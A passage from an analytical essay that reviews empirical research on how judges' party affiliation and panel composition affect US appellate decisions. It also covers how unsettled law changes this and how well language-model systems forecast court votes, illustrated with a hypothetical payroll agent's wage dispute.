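| Relief for a defendant in a criminal appeal | 31 | 31 | 40 | 34 |
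| Average of all 13 subjects | 34 | 39 | 50 | 61 |

The first four rows fit the hypotheses fairly well, although the biggest change comes at different points. In affirmative action cases, it comes between panels with one Democratic appointee and panels with two, and in sex discrimination cases, between panels with two and panels with three.

Sunstein and colleagues found a party effect but no panel effect in abortion and death penalty cases. In abortion cases, Democratic appointees voted for the pro-choice side 70 percent of the time and Republican appointees 49 percent, and neither group's votes changed much depending on who else was on the panel. The researchers suggest that judges' convictions on these subjects are too strong for colleagues to sway. That is plausible, but they found only 101 abortion cases, so they could have missed a moderate panel effect.

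The abortion row also shows that panel makeup can change outcomes even if no judge influences another. If each of three judges independently votes for a result with probability p, the chance that at least two of them do so is

3p² − 2p³

With p at .70, the formula gives .78, which is the actual share of pro-choice results on DDD panels. The result is higher than p because a majority vote amplifies any leaning the judges have in common.

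Neither the appointing president's party nor the panel's makeup made a noticeable difference in three subjects: owners' claims that the government had taken their property without compensation, challenges to federal statutes under the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate interstate trade, and criminal appeals. In the Commerce Clause cases, Republican appointees voted to uphold the statute 95 percent of the time and Democratic appointees more than 99 percent. The criminal appeals showed no noticeable difference even though Sunstein and colleagues had picked three circuits with a reputation for ideological splits.

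They offer two explanations and say that their data cannot show which is right. Precedent in these subjects may be clear enough to leave little room for disagreement, or the two parties' appointees may agree on the principles. They add that criminal defendants rarely pay for their own appeals, so many file appeals that any judge would reject.

The results also vary by circuit. The party effect was 27 points in the Ninth Circuit and less than 8 in the Third, Fifth and Seventh. Circuits with larger party effects generally had larger panel effects too. The main exception was the Sixth Circuit, where the face-scan appeal would go, which had a party effect of 12 to 17 points and no panel effect. These circuit differences are weak evidence for a forecast, because dividing fewer than 5,000 cases among twelve circuits leaves small and uneven samples.

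A colleague's sex, as well as party, may affect how a judge votes. Kastellec cites three studies in which male judges were more likely to support discrimination claims when a woman sat on the panel. Sunstein and colleagues looked for such an effect in sexual harassment cases and did not find one.

### From contested subjects to the whole docket

Few cases in the courts of appeals involve affirmative action or abortion. For a more representative picture, Kastellec used Songer's random sample of published opinions, analysing about 11,500 decisions from 1961 to 2002 that were clearly liberal or conservative. Until the mid-1980s, RRR and DDD panels reached liberal results at similar rates, about 45 percent each in 1981–85. By 2000–02 the rates had diverged to 29 percent for RRR and 52 percent for DDD.

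These extremes occur in a minority of appeals. Kastellec found that since the mid-1950s, 70 to 80 percent of panels have included at least one appointee of each party.

*The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen 2024) uses a much broader set of cases, about 650,000 published and unpublished decisions from 1985 to 2020 on every kind of subject. There were too many to decide one by one which side was liberal, so Cohen measured whether the panel favoured the party that judges might see as weaker, such as a prisoner, an immigrant, a criminal defendant, or an individual in a civil suit against an institution. The face-scan appeal, between a worker and a company, would belong to this last category.

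Cohen published the final version of her article in 2025, and Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec reproduce its main estimates. Compared with RRR panels, outcomes favoured the weaker party 1.2 percentage points more often on DRR panels, 3.5 points more often on DDR panels and 7.1 points more often on DDD panels. These comparisons are between panels in the same circuit and year, adjusted for factors such as the type of appeal.

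Cohen found this tendency in all six of her categories of unequal parties. In civil suits between parties of seemingly equal power, she found instead that panels with more Democratic appointees were less likely to defer to the district court. Together, these categories cover more than 90 percent of the cases, a figure the draft's abstract highlights.

The 90 percent figure is the share of appeals in categories where Cohen detected a difference between panels, not the share that politics decides. Suppose that RRR panels would rule for the weaker party in 130 of a category's 1,000 appeals. By Cohen's average estimate, DDD panels would do so in 201. The change of panel would alter about 71 results, or somewhat more if a few cases flip in the other direction, and leave roughly 929 the same. All 1,000 appeals would still count towards the 90 percent. Between DRR and DDR panels, which are both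 common, the difference is only 23 cases in 1,000.

The sample is large enough to detect an effect as small as the estimated 1.2 points. The standard error is 0.2, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but few litigants would notice it. Cohen says that political affiliation influences outcomes without determining them, and that law and the lower court's findings of fact probably matter substantially.

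In their earlier study, Sunstein and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of the size Cohen measured in criminal appeals. Their sample had 1,176 criminal cases, in which Democratic appointees voted for the defendant 36 percent of the time and Republican appointees 33 percent, a gap that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

It is less clear that Democratic appointees favour the weaker party as such. In about a fifth of the cases that Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec could classify, a win for the weaker party is the conservative result, as when an individual taxpayer beats the government. Democratic appointees' tendency to side with the weaker party was much smaller in those cases. It disappeared in some versions of the analysis, though not after they corrected for coding errors. So part of what Cohen measured seems to be ordinary left-right politics.

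Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec also measured the panel effect directly in their database of about 440,000 published opinions. They call a vote aligned when a Democratic appointee votes for a liberal result or a Republican appointee for a conservative one. Their model is

Y = β₁M + β₂L + judge + circuit-year + error

Y is 1 if the vote is aligned and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the judge belongs to the majority party on a mixed panel, and L is 1 if she is the only appointee of her party. The judge term allows a comparison of the same judge's votes on different panels, and the circuit-year term limits that comparison to the same court and year.

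On unified panels, 56.6 percent of votes were aligned. If party were unrelated to votes, one would expect about 50 percent. On mixed panels, the rate was 2.3 percentage points lower for judges of the majority party and 4.8 points lower for the lone judge from the other party.

These effects are far smaller than those in the contested subjects. In the table of votes from Sunstein and colleagues, being outnumbered lowers the aligned share by 18 points for a Democratic appointee and by 14 for a Republican one. The newer estimates cover every subject that reaches a published opinion and average over the years from 1892 to 2025. Before 1960, the aligned rate was around 50 percent and judges in all three positions voted alike, so the long-run average understates the present effect.

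Researchers disagree about when the change happened. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec find that the gaps began growing around 1960, while Kastellec had earlier dated the split between unified panels to the late 1980s. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who studied how often panels reverse lower courts, place the change after 2000. The different measures they used probably explain part of the disagreement.

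A language model and a set of fixed rules, rather than human coders, labelled most of the 440,000 opinions as liberal or conservative. The model extracted facts such as the issue, the types of litigants and the winner, and the rules, which came from an existing codebook, turned these facts into a label. For example, a taxpayer's win in a federal tax case always counts as conservative. The labels matched those of human coders in about 80 percent of cases, with 93 percent agreement in criminal cases but only 67 percent in labour cases, which would presumably include a dispute over unpaid minutes.

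If the errors are random, they make the effect look too small. With one label in five reversed, a true drop of 8 points would appear as 4.8. Errors that vary with the panel's makeup would be more worrying, because they could create a difference where none exists. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec report that their qualitative conclusions hold after formal corrections for coding error.

Across the studies, a lone Republican appointee unexpectedly seems to change a Democratic majority's results more than a lone Democratic appointee changes a Republican majority's. In Cohen's estimates, replacing one judge on a DDD panel with a Republican appointee lowers the weaker party's success rate by 3.6 points, while replacing one judge on an RRR panel with a Democratic appointee raises it by only 1.2. Kastellec found a 17-point difference between DDD and DDR panels in 2000–02 and essentially none between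 RRR and DRR panels.

### Why a colleague's politics would matter

The simplest explanation for the panel effect is that judges dislike dissenting. A dissent does not change the result, takes extra work to write, and may annoy people the judge will work with for decades. Sunstein and colleagues describe an informal bargain on many courts, in which judges let each other's opinions pass unless they disagree strongly. A judge may also take her two colleagues' agreement as a sign that she is wrong.

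The figures on dissent fit this explanation. When a published decision goes against the side her party usually takes, a judge on a unified panel dissents about 2 percent of the time, according to Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec. The only judge from her party on a mixed panel dissents more often, but still only about 5 percent of the time.

Reluctance to dissent explains why the lone judge's vote changes. How it could change the outcome is less clear, since the other two judges already have a majority. Sunstein and colleagues tested whether majority voting alone could account for the outcomes. In the subjects where panel makeup mattered, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 50 percent. They calculated how often each type of panel would reach a liberal result if its judges voted independently at those rates. The predicted gap between RRR and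 DDD panels was 23 percentage points, but the actual gap was 35, so they concluded that something besides majority voting must affect outcomes.

This conclusion is less secure than it looks. The 34 and 50 percent are rates of votes cast on panels, after judges have already deferred to one another. How far apart the two groups would be if each judge decided alone is unknown, as Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the private rates were 35 and 60 percent:

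| Percentage of liberal outcomes | RRR | DRR | DDR | DDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 29 | 36 | 49 | 64 |
| Predicted from rates of 34 and 50 | 27 | 34 | 42 | 50 |
| Predicted from rates of 35 and 60 | 28 | 40 | 53 | 65 |

With these rates, majority voting comes within four points of every actual figure. If outnumbered judges usually go along with the result, their recorded votes will also look closer together than their private views. The exercise proves little, because the rates were chosen to fit and a very strong claim will attract all three judges at once. But it shows that much of the pattern could arise without judges changing one another's minds. Majority voting does not reproduce the greater effect of a lone Republican appointee, which none of the usual explanations obviously predicts either.

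A second explanation is deliberation. A judge from the other party may raise arguments that her colleagues would not have thought of or taken seriously. Without her, like-minded judges may reinforce each other's views. Experiments have found this in other groups. Juries inclined to award punitive damages, for example, typically settle on more than their median member wanted before the discussion. One objection is that the lawyers on both sides have already made the arguments. Sunstein and colleagues answer that lawyers argue before every panel, so their arguments cannot explain why panels differ. That is true, but it doesn't show that three like-minded judges overlook arguments in the briefs.

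Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller proposed in 1998 that a panel's lone Democratic or Republican appointee acts as a potential whistleblower. If her colleagues want a result that the law does not support, she can threaten to expose them in a dissent, which might attract the attention of the full circuit or the Supreme Court. They studied D.C. Circuit cases under the *Chevron* doctrine, which at the time required courts to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. According to a summary by Sunstein and colleagues, when a Republican majority could be expected to dislike the agency's decision, panels of three Republican appointees struck it down 67 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for panels of two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee.

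Deliberation would also predict this result, since a Democratic appointee could have persuaded her colleagues that *Chevron* required them to uphold the agency. Neither account easily explains the cases in which Democratic majorities could be expected to like the agency's decision. In those cases, DDD panels upheld the agency 71 percent of the time and DDR panels 84 percent, though the difference may be due to chance. If like-minded judges push each other further, DDD panels should have upheld the agency more often than DDR panels. A whistleblower would have had nothing to expose, because the doctrine and the majority's preference both favored upholding the agency.

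The last explanation is that judges bargain over the opinion. Two Republican appointees who want to hold that checking a worker's identity is never work might accept a narrower holding, that four minutes is too short to count, in return for a Democratic appointee's vote. Studies that count votes would record a 3–0 win for the company either way, so they may understate how much a lone judge changes the law.

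Researchers could separate these explanations by testing cases where their predictions differ. The whistleblower account implies that a lone judge has more influence when the full circuit is likely to agree with her. New appointments that shift the full court towards her side would strengthen her threat without changing her arguments. Her influence should also be limited to cases where the majority's preferred result conflicts with established doctrine. If deliberation explains her influence, it should not depend on who might review the case, and records of the judges' tentative votes would show some of them changing their minds after discussion.

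If judges simply want to avoid the burden of dissenting, they should dissent more when that burden is lighter. Sunstein and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing new judges with long-serving ones, and judges whose chambers are close together with those who rarely see each other. If judges bargain, mixed panels should write narrower holdings than unified panels in cases with the same result. A machine-coded collection of opinions makes that comparison more practical than it was in 2004. All of the explanations can be true, in different cases or even in the same one.

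### Judge Edwards and the doubts about the data

Harry Edwards, a former chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, has been the best-known critic of the idea that politics drives appellate decisions. He wrote in 1985 that "the law—and not the personal politics of individual judges" controls most cases in the courts of appeals. Cohen, who argues against him, reports that Edwards and Patricia Wald, another former chief judge of that court, accepted that ideology often matters in the Supreme Court but held that appeals judges face more routine cases and are meaningfully constrained in deciding them. Edwards also stresses collegiality, by which he means that judges on a panel share an interest in getting the law right and are willing to persuade and be persuaded.

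Much of Edwards's position is consistent with the measured effects. If replacing an RRR panel with a DDD panel changes about 7 results in 100, he can still say that law controls most cases. Even in the contested subjects, Democratic appointees cast about half their votes for the conservative side. The panel effect does not refute his account of collegiality either, because a lone judge who wins over her colleagues, or changes her mind after listening to them, is doing what he describes.

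The evidence counts against the stronger claim that a judge's political background is irrelevant to the outcome. Cohen found small differences even in subjects that seem apolitical. Defenders of the traditional view also cite the high rate of unanimous decisions, but this is weak evidence that judges agree. An outnumbered judge who joins 95 percent of the decisions that go against her party's usual side may agree with them, or may have decided that dissenting was not worth the effort.

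Case assignment may also not be strictly random. No statute requires random panels, and Kastellec says only that each circuit's system "resembles" random assignment. Cohen mentions studies that found departures from strict randomness. Court staff work around vacations, avoid giving a judge several weeks of sittings in a row, respect senior judges' scheduling wishes, and replace judges who have to withdraw from a case. She reports that these studies concluded the departures were small and unrelated to what researchers want to measure. Cohen's own estimates depend on random assignment, so she is not a neutral reader of that literature, but she also cites several tests that found the assumption valid.

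How much this matters depends on which step is not random. If a clerk avoids putting three Republican appointees together but then assigns the cases blindly, RRR panels become rarer, but the comparison stays fair. It fails if certain kinds of cases go to certain kinds of panels. For example, if senior judges turned down long regulatory appeals and most of those judges were Republican appointees, the effect of hearing different cases would be mistaken for an effect of the judges' politics.

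Pooling cases from different years can cause a similar problem even when assignment is random. DDD panels are more common when Democratic presidents have recently filled many seats, and the law may differ in those years. Sunstein and colleagues adjusted their main model for circuit and subject but not for year. Cohen's study and the one by Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec both compare panels within the same circuit and year, so their smaller estimates are less prone to this error.

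The reliance on published opinions is a more serious limitation. Sunstein and colleagues defend it by saying that unpublished cases are mostly easy, and they wanted to study hard ones. But judges decide whether to publish after they know the result. If unified panels tend to publish only the decisions they are proud of, the published record will exaggerate the differences between panels. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec note that a dissent may itself be a reason to publish, which would make judges look more divided than they are.

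Cohen's data reduce this concern, because they include unpublished decisions and she finds the association in those too. The effect does seem larger in published cases. When Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec applied her definitions to published cases alone, for the years 1971 to 2025, the gap between RRR and DDD panels was 10.8 points, compared with her 7.1 for all cases. The different years may explain some of the difference.

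## Does ideology weigh more where the law is unsettled?

Published opinions usually deal with harder questions than unpublished ones, so the wider gap between panels in published cases is what we would expect if judges' politics mattered more where the law is unclear. Early in their 2004 article, Sunstein and colleagues mention the possibility that judges' attitudes will predict their votes in hard cases. More precisely, the hypothesis is that the weaker the controlling legal materials are, the more the outcome depends on who the judges are. If that is right, an average over all appeals understates how much the judges matter in a dispute like the one over the face scan.

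### Two versions of the hypothesis

A simple model of one judge's vote shows how this could happen:

Pr(conservative vote) = 1 / (1 + e^−(L + bJ))

L measures how strongly the law and the facts favour the conservative side, and is 0 when they are balanced. J is the judge's position, from −2 for the most liberal judges to +2 for the most conservative, and b is the weight of that position in her vote. Suppose b is 0.12. If L is 0, the most liberal judge has a 44 percent chance of voting conservatively and the most conservative judge a 56 percent chance, a gap of 12 points. If L is 4, both chances are about 98 percent and the gap is less than one point.

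Judges' politics would therefore matter more in unsettled cases even if b were the same in every case. A stronger version of the hypothesis is that b itself is larger when precedent doesn't settle the case, because judges feel freer to follow their preferences.

Averages over all appeals cannot test either version, because most appeals are routine. Cohen's average gap of 7 points between RRR and DDD panels could come from a gap of 7 points in every appeal, or from a gap of 50 points in one appeal out of ten and little more than 2 points in the rest.

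Comparing subjects doesn't isolate the effect of unsettled law either. Democratic and Republican appointees voted differently in affirmative action cases but not in criminal appeals, but affirmative action may be both less settled and more politically charged than the typical criminal appeal. A good test would compare settled and unsettled questions within one subject, in the same courts and years, with similar litigants and stakes. Someone would also have to classify the questions as settled or unsettled without knowing the votes, because almost any question looks unsettled after a 2–1 decision.

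### Cases of first impression

Lindquist and Cross (2005), in *Empirically Testing Dworkin's Chain Novel Theory*, came fairly close to this design. They studied cases of first impression, which raise a legal question that no precedent governs. The title refers to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of judges to novelists who each add a chapter to the same book, with earlier chapters leaving each writer less freedom than the one before.

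They found 284 cases from 1984 to 1988 in which a judge on the Second, Fifth, Ninth or D.C. Circuit expressly described an issue as one of first impression, and compared them with 600 random cases from the same courts and years. They scored each judge's ideology from −2 to +2 using lawyers' descriptions in a professional directory. Their model of 2,097 votes also took account of the types of litigants, whether the case came from the South, which side was defending the ruling below, and whether outside groups had filed briefs.

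In the random cases, b was 0.121. It was more than twice as large in the cases of first impression, at 0.274, which supports the stronger version of the hypothesis. The next table converts the estimates into the percentage-point gap between the most liberal and most conservative judges in the chance of casting a conservative vote, when everything else about the case is evenly balanced.

| | Random cases | Cases of first impression |
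|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 12 | 27 |
| Civil rights and civil liberties | 14 | 73 |
| Criminal | 7 | 27 |

The civil rights figure is striking, but it comes from only 393 votes. The increase in criminal cases was not statistically significant, and since more than 77 percent of criminal votes were conservative, few of those cases were evenly balanced. Even the estimate for all subjects together is imprecise. If the true weight in random cases is 0.121, the 95 percent confidence interval for the weight in cases of first impression runs from a quarter larger than that to more than three times as large.

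Lindquist and Cross think judges are unlikely to falsely call a question new so that they can decide it freely, because lawyers and other judges would notice, and dissenting judges very rarely disputed the label. They also point out that their search missed new questions that nobody described as new. If some of those ended up in the random sample, the true difference is larger than the one they measured.

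A more serious problem is that cases of first impression may differ from other cases in ways besides the lack of precedent. Outside groups filed briefs in 6.8 percent of them, compared with 1.7 percent of the random cases. The model adjusts for the briefs themselves, but groups file briefs when they care about an issue, and judges may care more about those issues too. Some of the extra weight of ideology could therefore come from the importance of the issues rather than the lack of precedent.

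Lindquist and Cross review earlier research that fits their result for settled law. One study of the Sixth Circuit in 1995 and 1996 found that panels treated the circuit's own precedents favourably more than 80 percent of the time. When a panel set a precedent aside, usually by finding that the facts were different, its ideology had no significant influence on that choice.

### When more precedent means more freedom

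Lindquist and Cross also tested whether ideology keeps fading as precedents accumulate, and found evidence against Dworkin's view that it does. They studied more than 700 decisions from five courts of appeals on section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights "under color of" state law. The Supreme Court revived the statute in 1961, so they could follow the case law over thirty years, almost from its beginning. The influence of precedent held steady or grew at first, then declined as more decisions accumulated, and judges seemed to have more room to follow their preferences.

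One possible reason is that courts add exceptions to a rule, and then exceptions to the exceptions, until a judge can find a respectable precedent for either side. Lindquist and Cross quote Judge Patricia Wald's remark that there is "precedent nowadays for virtually every proposition". But the precedents accumulated during the same decades in which, as Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec found, Democratic and Republican appointees were growing apart. The effect of more precedent is therefore hard to separate from the effect of more partisan judges.

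The number of relevant cases is a poor measure of how settled a question is. A payroll agent that found forty decisions on unpaid minutes before a shift might still face an unsettled question if the rulings were split evenly between employers and workers.

### How often circuits disagree about new questions

If new questions leave judges free to follow their politics, courts with different politics should often answer them differently. Taboni (2025), in *The Path of Law*, collected 239 new questions of federal law about searches, criminal law and free speech, along with the first decision from every circuit found to have answered each one, 1,326 decisions in all. The circuits disagreed on 83 questions, or 35 percent. The second circuit to decide disagreed with the first about one time in five. Where six circuits had agreed, the chance that the seventh would disagree was below 5 percent.

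This is a lot of agreement for questions without controlling precedent, though some of it comes from courts following one another. When only one circuit disagreed, it tended to be one of the first to decide. The later a circuit decided, the more often the remaining circuits agreed with it. Neither pattern should appear if the courts decided independently.

Taboni's theoretical model suggests a reason why uncertainty might not always give politics more room. Suppose the police point a thermal camera at a house, and a court must decide whether to exclude the evidence. The court prefers to exclude it, the liberal result, if

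x + ω ≥ y

where x is how intrusive the search looks on the known facts, ω is an unknown correction, and y is the court's threshold, which is lower for a liberal court. The correction could be anything from −Ω to Ω. The court also gets a hint about the right answer, mainly from the lawyers' arguments, and the hint is correct with probability p. The first court to decide follows the hint if x lies within

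Ω(2p − 1)

of its threshold, and otherwise ignores it. If Ω is 0.2 and p is 0.75, a court with a threshold of 0.5 follows the hint whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.6. Doubling the uncertainty doubles the width of that band. A new question can leave a judge unsure which answer she would prefer, and in that state the arguments may sway her more than they would in a familiar kind of case.

To see whether politics still mattered, Taboni paired circuits that had answered the same question and measured the ideological distance between their panels. Overall, distance had no detectable effect on whether the panels disagreed, because two opposite effects cancelled out. More liberal panels leaned towards liberal answers. When the earlier panel had reached a liberal result, a later panel was more likely to disagree the further it was to the conservative side of the earlier one, and more likely to agree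 the further it was to the liberal side.

The effect is moderate. When two panels were as far apart as an average liberal panel and an average conservative one, the later panel was about 10 percentage points more likely to disagree with the earlier decision if that decision matched the earlier panel's leaning relative to the later one than if it went against it. Taboni calls this notable next to the 35 percent of questions on which circuits split, though the comparison is a little loose because the 35 percent counts whole questions and the 10 points refer to pairs of courts. Every question in the data was new, so the study shows how much politics matters where precedent is missing, but not whether it matters less where precedent exists.

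### Published opinions and trial judges from the other party

Comparing published with unpublished cases is a rougher test, but it covers far more appeals. In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2024) studied more than 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020. They found that panels were harder on trial judges appointed by the other party, but only in published cases after 2000. The contrast between published and unpublished cases is what the hypothesis predicts.

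The revised version, Cohen and Dehejia (2025), in *Judges Judging Judges*, gives estimates for published cases after 2000, when panels reversed about 37 percent of the rulings they reviewed. This table, calculated from those estimates, shows how many percentage points more often each kind of panel reversed a trial judge than RRR panels reversed Republican appointees:

| Trial judge | RRR | DRR | DDR | DDD |
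|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | 0 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Democratic appointee | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 10.1 |

Panels made up entirely of one party's appointees reversed trial judges appointed by the other party 3.5 points more often than those appointed by their own. The abstract of the 2024 version gave 6.9 points for panels of Democratic appointees, but that number seems to be the sum of the gaps for all-Democratic and all-Republican panels, so it is about twice the gap for either. The smaller figure is better for forecasting.

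The revision also weakens the contrast with unpublished cases. Judges choose which decisions to publish, and when Cohen and Dehejia accounted for this by modelling reversal and publication together, they found harsher treatment of the other party's trial judges in unpublished cases too. The pattern may therefore not be specific to unsettled law.

They found similar effects in ideological and non-ideological cases, and infer that political affinity between judges plays a part alongside differences in legal philosophy. But they also cite Epstein, Landes and Posner's study of about 4,500 appeals, in which the political direction of the trial judge's ruling influenced the panel and the trial judge's own ideology did not. So Republican appointees on appeals courts may reverse Democratic trial judges more often because they dislike more of those judges' rulings. The similar result in cases labeled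 non-ideological counts against this explanation, but only if those cases really had no political side.

### Federal agencies and the threat of reversal

Cases about federal agencies offer another test of the hypothesis, because the Supreme Court changed what judges must do with an unclear statute. Under *Chevron*, judges were supposed to defer to the agency. In 2024, the Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what the statute means. If the hypothesis is right, Democratic and Republican appointees should now disagree more in these cases.

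Cross and Tiller's study of the D.C. Circuit showed that *Chevron* did not remove politics from judges' decisions. Comparing judges' votes before and after *Chevron* was overruled also requires care, because the presidency changed hands in January 2025. Agencies therefore began to defend different policies soon after the doctrine changed, and either change could explain a shift in votes.

In *Law, Fact, and the Threat of Reversal From Above*, Smith used computer analysis of text to measure how far disputes in agency cases depended on facts and how far on legal standards. Judges' ideology mattered more in decisions that depended heavily on facts and less in those that depended heavily on law, which complicates the hypothesis that ideology weighs more where the law is unsettled. Smith's explanation is that higher courts are less likely to review factual disputes, so judges have less reason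 to fear reversal in them.

Whether the face-scan worker must be paid is largely a question of law, and a disagreement between circuits would make Supreme Court review more likely. On Smith's account, both should restrain the panel. This doesn't contradict Lindquist and Cross, because Smith's measure does not separate settled legal questions from open ones. But Smith's account suggests that a judge's freedom depends on who might correct her as well as on how clear the law is.

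### Why an experiment can point the other way

Unlike court records, an experiment can show how judges decide the same case when its politics are changed. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016) asked judges and members of the public to apply ambiguous statutes to politically charged facts. The political cues that influenced the public had little effect on the judges. This result seems to conflict with the voting studies, because if ideology fills gaps in the law, it should affect how judges read ambiguous statutes.

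The artificial cases may be part of the answer. A judge in an experiment has no colleagues to bargain with and no real parties in front of her, and she may guess that the researchers are looking for bias. Trained lawyers may also recognise an answer in a statute that looks ambiguous to most people. For them, L would be far from 0, so their politics would hardly matter even if b were large.

Real appeals, however, come from disputes that people chose to fight. When the law clearly favours one side, the parties often settle or never go to court. The new questions that reach a panel are therefore likely to have good arguments on both sides, and a few problems written by researchers may be less evenly balanced. If so, the voting studies overstate how much politics matters in the unclear questions that people face every day, most of which never reach a judge.

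Ideology may also work through a judge's method of reading statutes. One judge might read the word "work" narrowly in every wage case while another reads it broadly. An experiment that varied whether the employer was a conservative church or a progressive charity would find no political bias, because neither judge would change her vote. The two would still disagree about the face scan. If Republican presidents tend to appoint judges who read such statutes narrowly, the appointing party will predict votes even though nobody is favouring a political side.

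### Forecasting one unsettled question

In the face-scan case, the evidence justifies giving a judge's politics more weight than in the average appeal, but not enough to decide the forecast. If we assume for simplicity that the judge-blind forecast of 55 percent for the worker applies to each judge's vote, the weight that Lindquist and Cross found in random cases raises the chance to about 58 percent for a moderately liberal judge and lowers it to about 52 percent for a moderately conservative one. The weight from cases of first impression gives 62 and 48 percent.

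Those weights come from four circuits in the 1980s, and the Sixth was not among them. The two parties' appointees have since moved further apart, which is a reason to expect larger differences today. Neither Lindquist and Cross nor Taboni measured the effect separately for wage disputes. The civil rights estimate is too uncertain to apply to wage disputes, and the subjects are too different.

The imagined Ninth Circuit ruling for workers may be better evidence than any guess about the judges. In Taboni's data, the second circuit to decide a new question agreed with the first about four times in five. Those questions concerned crime and speech, so the rate may not carry over exactly, but it is a reason for the agent to raise its forecast above 55 percent before considering anyone's politics. If the agent then learned that the Ninth Circuit panel was much more liberal than the Sixth Circuit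 panel, it should undo some of that increase. A ruling for workers from a conservative panel would deserve more weight, because judges who usually lean the other way would have found the argument convincing.

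## What knowing the judges adds to a forecast

Lindquist and Cross measured how much a judge's ideology mattered in past votes, but a forecaster needs to know whether information about the judges would help her predict open cases more accurately. A forecasting system's overall accuracy doesn't show this. A system that gets eight cases out of ten right may be relying on the facts, the lawyers' briefs or a simple pattern in the court's decisions, and it might do just as well without knowing who the judges are.

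The standard way to measure what one input contributes is an ablation. Researchers train a model on all the inputs, train it again without one of them, and test both versions on the same cases. Suppose a model trained on the legal materials and the judges' names predicts 73 of 100 appeals correctly, and the same model trained without the names predicts 70. The names then add three correct predictions per 100 appeals, regardless of whether 73 is a good score.

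The result depends on what other information the model uses. If the version without judges' names still includes which president appointed each judge, its accuracy will fall only slightly, because much of the same information remains. Adding names can also improve a crude model based only on the subject of a case more than one that makes good use of the briefs.

### Nine justices and 56 cases

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 on the votes of Supreme Court justices. His data cover about 9,000 votes since 2010. He trained the model on the terms up to 2023 and tested it on the 501 votes of the 2024 term, so that it could not learn that term's voting patterns from its other cases. The model uses information extracted from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument to estimate the probability that a particular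 justice will vote to reverse.

Stiglitz turns these probabilities into a forecast for the whole case by simulating the vote 10,000 times, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together. The forecast is the share of simulations in which the Court reverses.

Any such forecast has to beat a very simple rule. The Court tends to take cases in which it suspects that the lower court was wrong, so someone who always predicts reversal will usually be right. These are the percentages of correct predictions for the 2024 term:

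| | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65 | 73 |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70 | 71 |
| Stiglitz's full model | 74 | 82 |
| Human crowd on the website FantasySCOTUS | 81 | 76 |

The crowd has an advantage over Stiglitz's model because its members can read commentary and wait until just before the decision. The model has to make its prediction when the argument ends.

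The term had only 56 test cases, so 82 percent means 46 correct predictions, compared with 41 for the simple rule. The full model predicted that the Court would affirm in nine cases and was right in seven. Coin flips would get at least seven of nine right about 9 percent of the time, so the margin over the simple rule could be luck. The vote-level results rest on more data, but the nine votes in a case are not independent of one another. Stiglitz also urges caution about the case-level figure and is now publishing live predictions for the following term.

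None of these figures isolates how much the justices' identities improve the model's predictions. The simple rule uses no information about the justices or the cases, so the model's nine-point advantage on votes combines the effects of both. Stiglitz's ablation removed oral argument but kept the justices' identities. To measure what those identities add, he would need to test a version that uses the same documents but doesn't identify the justice whose vote is being predicted.

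### Before anyone has argued the case

The ablation still matters for an AI agent because oral argument provides some information about the judges, whose questions show how they react to the particular dispute. The version without oral argument can use what it learned from each justice's past votes, along with the briefs and the lower court's ruling. It got 40 cases right, one fewer than the simple rule. It predicted that the Court would affirm in seven cases and was right in three of them.

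In this small sample, a model given information about all nine justices and the full written case was no better at picking the winner than a rule of always predicting reversal. It was five points better than the rule on individual votes, which suggests that the justices' records and the documents contain some useful information.

The payroll agent has even less information. On payday nobody has sued, so there are no briefs and no lower court ruling. "Always predict reversal" doesn't help, because there is nothing to reverse. The agent has to predict how Sixth Circuit judges would read the statute, and their past votes come from a different court with a different kind of docket.

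Removing oral argument also lowered the model's accuracy by ten points or more for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, but hardly changed it for Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas, Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh. Without oral argument, the model predicted Gorsuch's votes correctly only about 55 percent of the time. The first three justices may reveal more in their questions, or their views may be harder to infer from the documents alone.

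In economic cases such as the face-scan dispute, argument did not improve the prediction of votes, so an agent may lose little by not having it to read. But the full model's published scores imply that it predicted reversal in all 16 economic cases and was right in 12, so even with every input it picked the winner no better than the simple rule did.

The model did best on cases decided in June, at the end of the term, when the Court tends to release its most controversial decisions. It predicted 90 percent of those outcomes correctly, compared with 67 percent for March to May. It also correctly predicted eight of the nine cases in which the Court split 6–3, often along familiar ideological lines, but only one of the six that the justices unanimously affirmed. Many of the cases with lopsided votes depended on narrow statutory or procedural questions that do not divide liberals from conservatives.

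Stiglitz's June cases show that a legally open question can still be easy to forecast, because everyone knows which six justices will vote together. Predictability, which he treats as a possible sign that the law gives people clear guidance, can therefore also come from the justices' politics. A dispute over four minutes of working time looks more like the technical cases, in which the justices' politics helped the model less.

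### A separate model for each judge

French custody appeals offer a more direct test of how a judge's identity affects outcomes. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) uses them because the Civil Code gives judges wide discretion. It allows a child to live with the mother, the father or both in turn, and it lists factors to consider without ranking them. French judges have no appointing party in the American sense, so the study examines individual habits rather than party.

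Zambrano used a language model to extract facts from 10,306 cases, such as what each parent asked for, what the child wanted and whether either parent had a history of abuse. Because a case can involve several children, the cases contained 18,937 rulings. He then trained simpler statistical models to predict where each child would live. He trained each of thirteen specialist models on the rulings of one presiding judge, and a general model on the pooled rulings of all the remaining judges.

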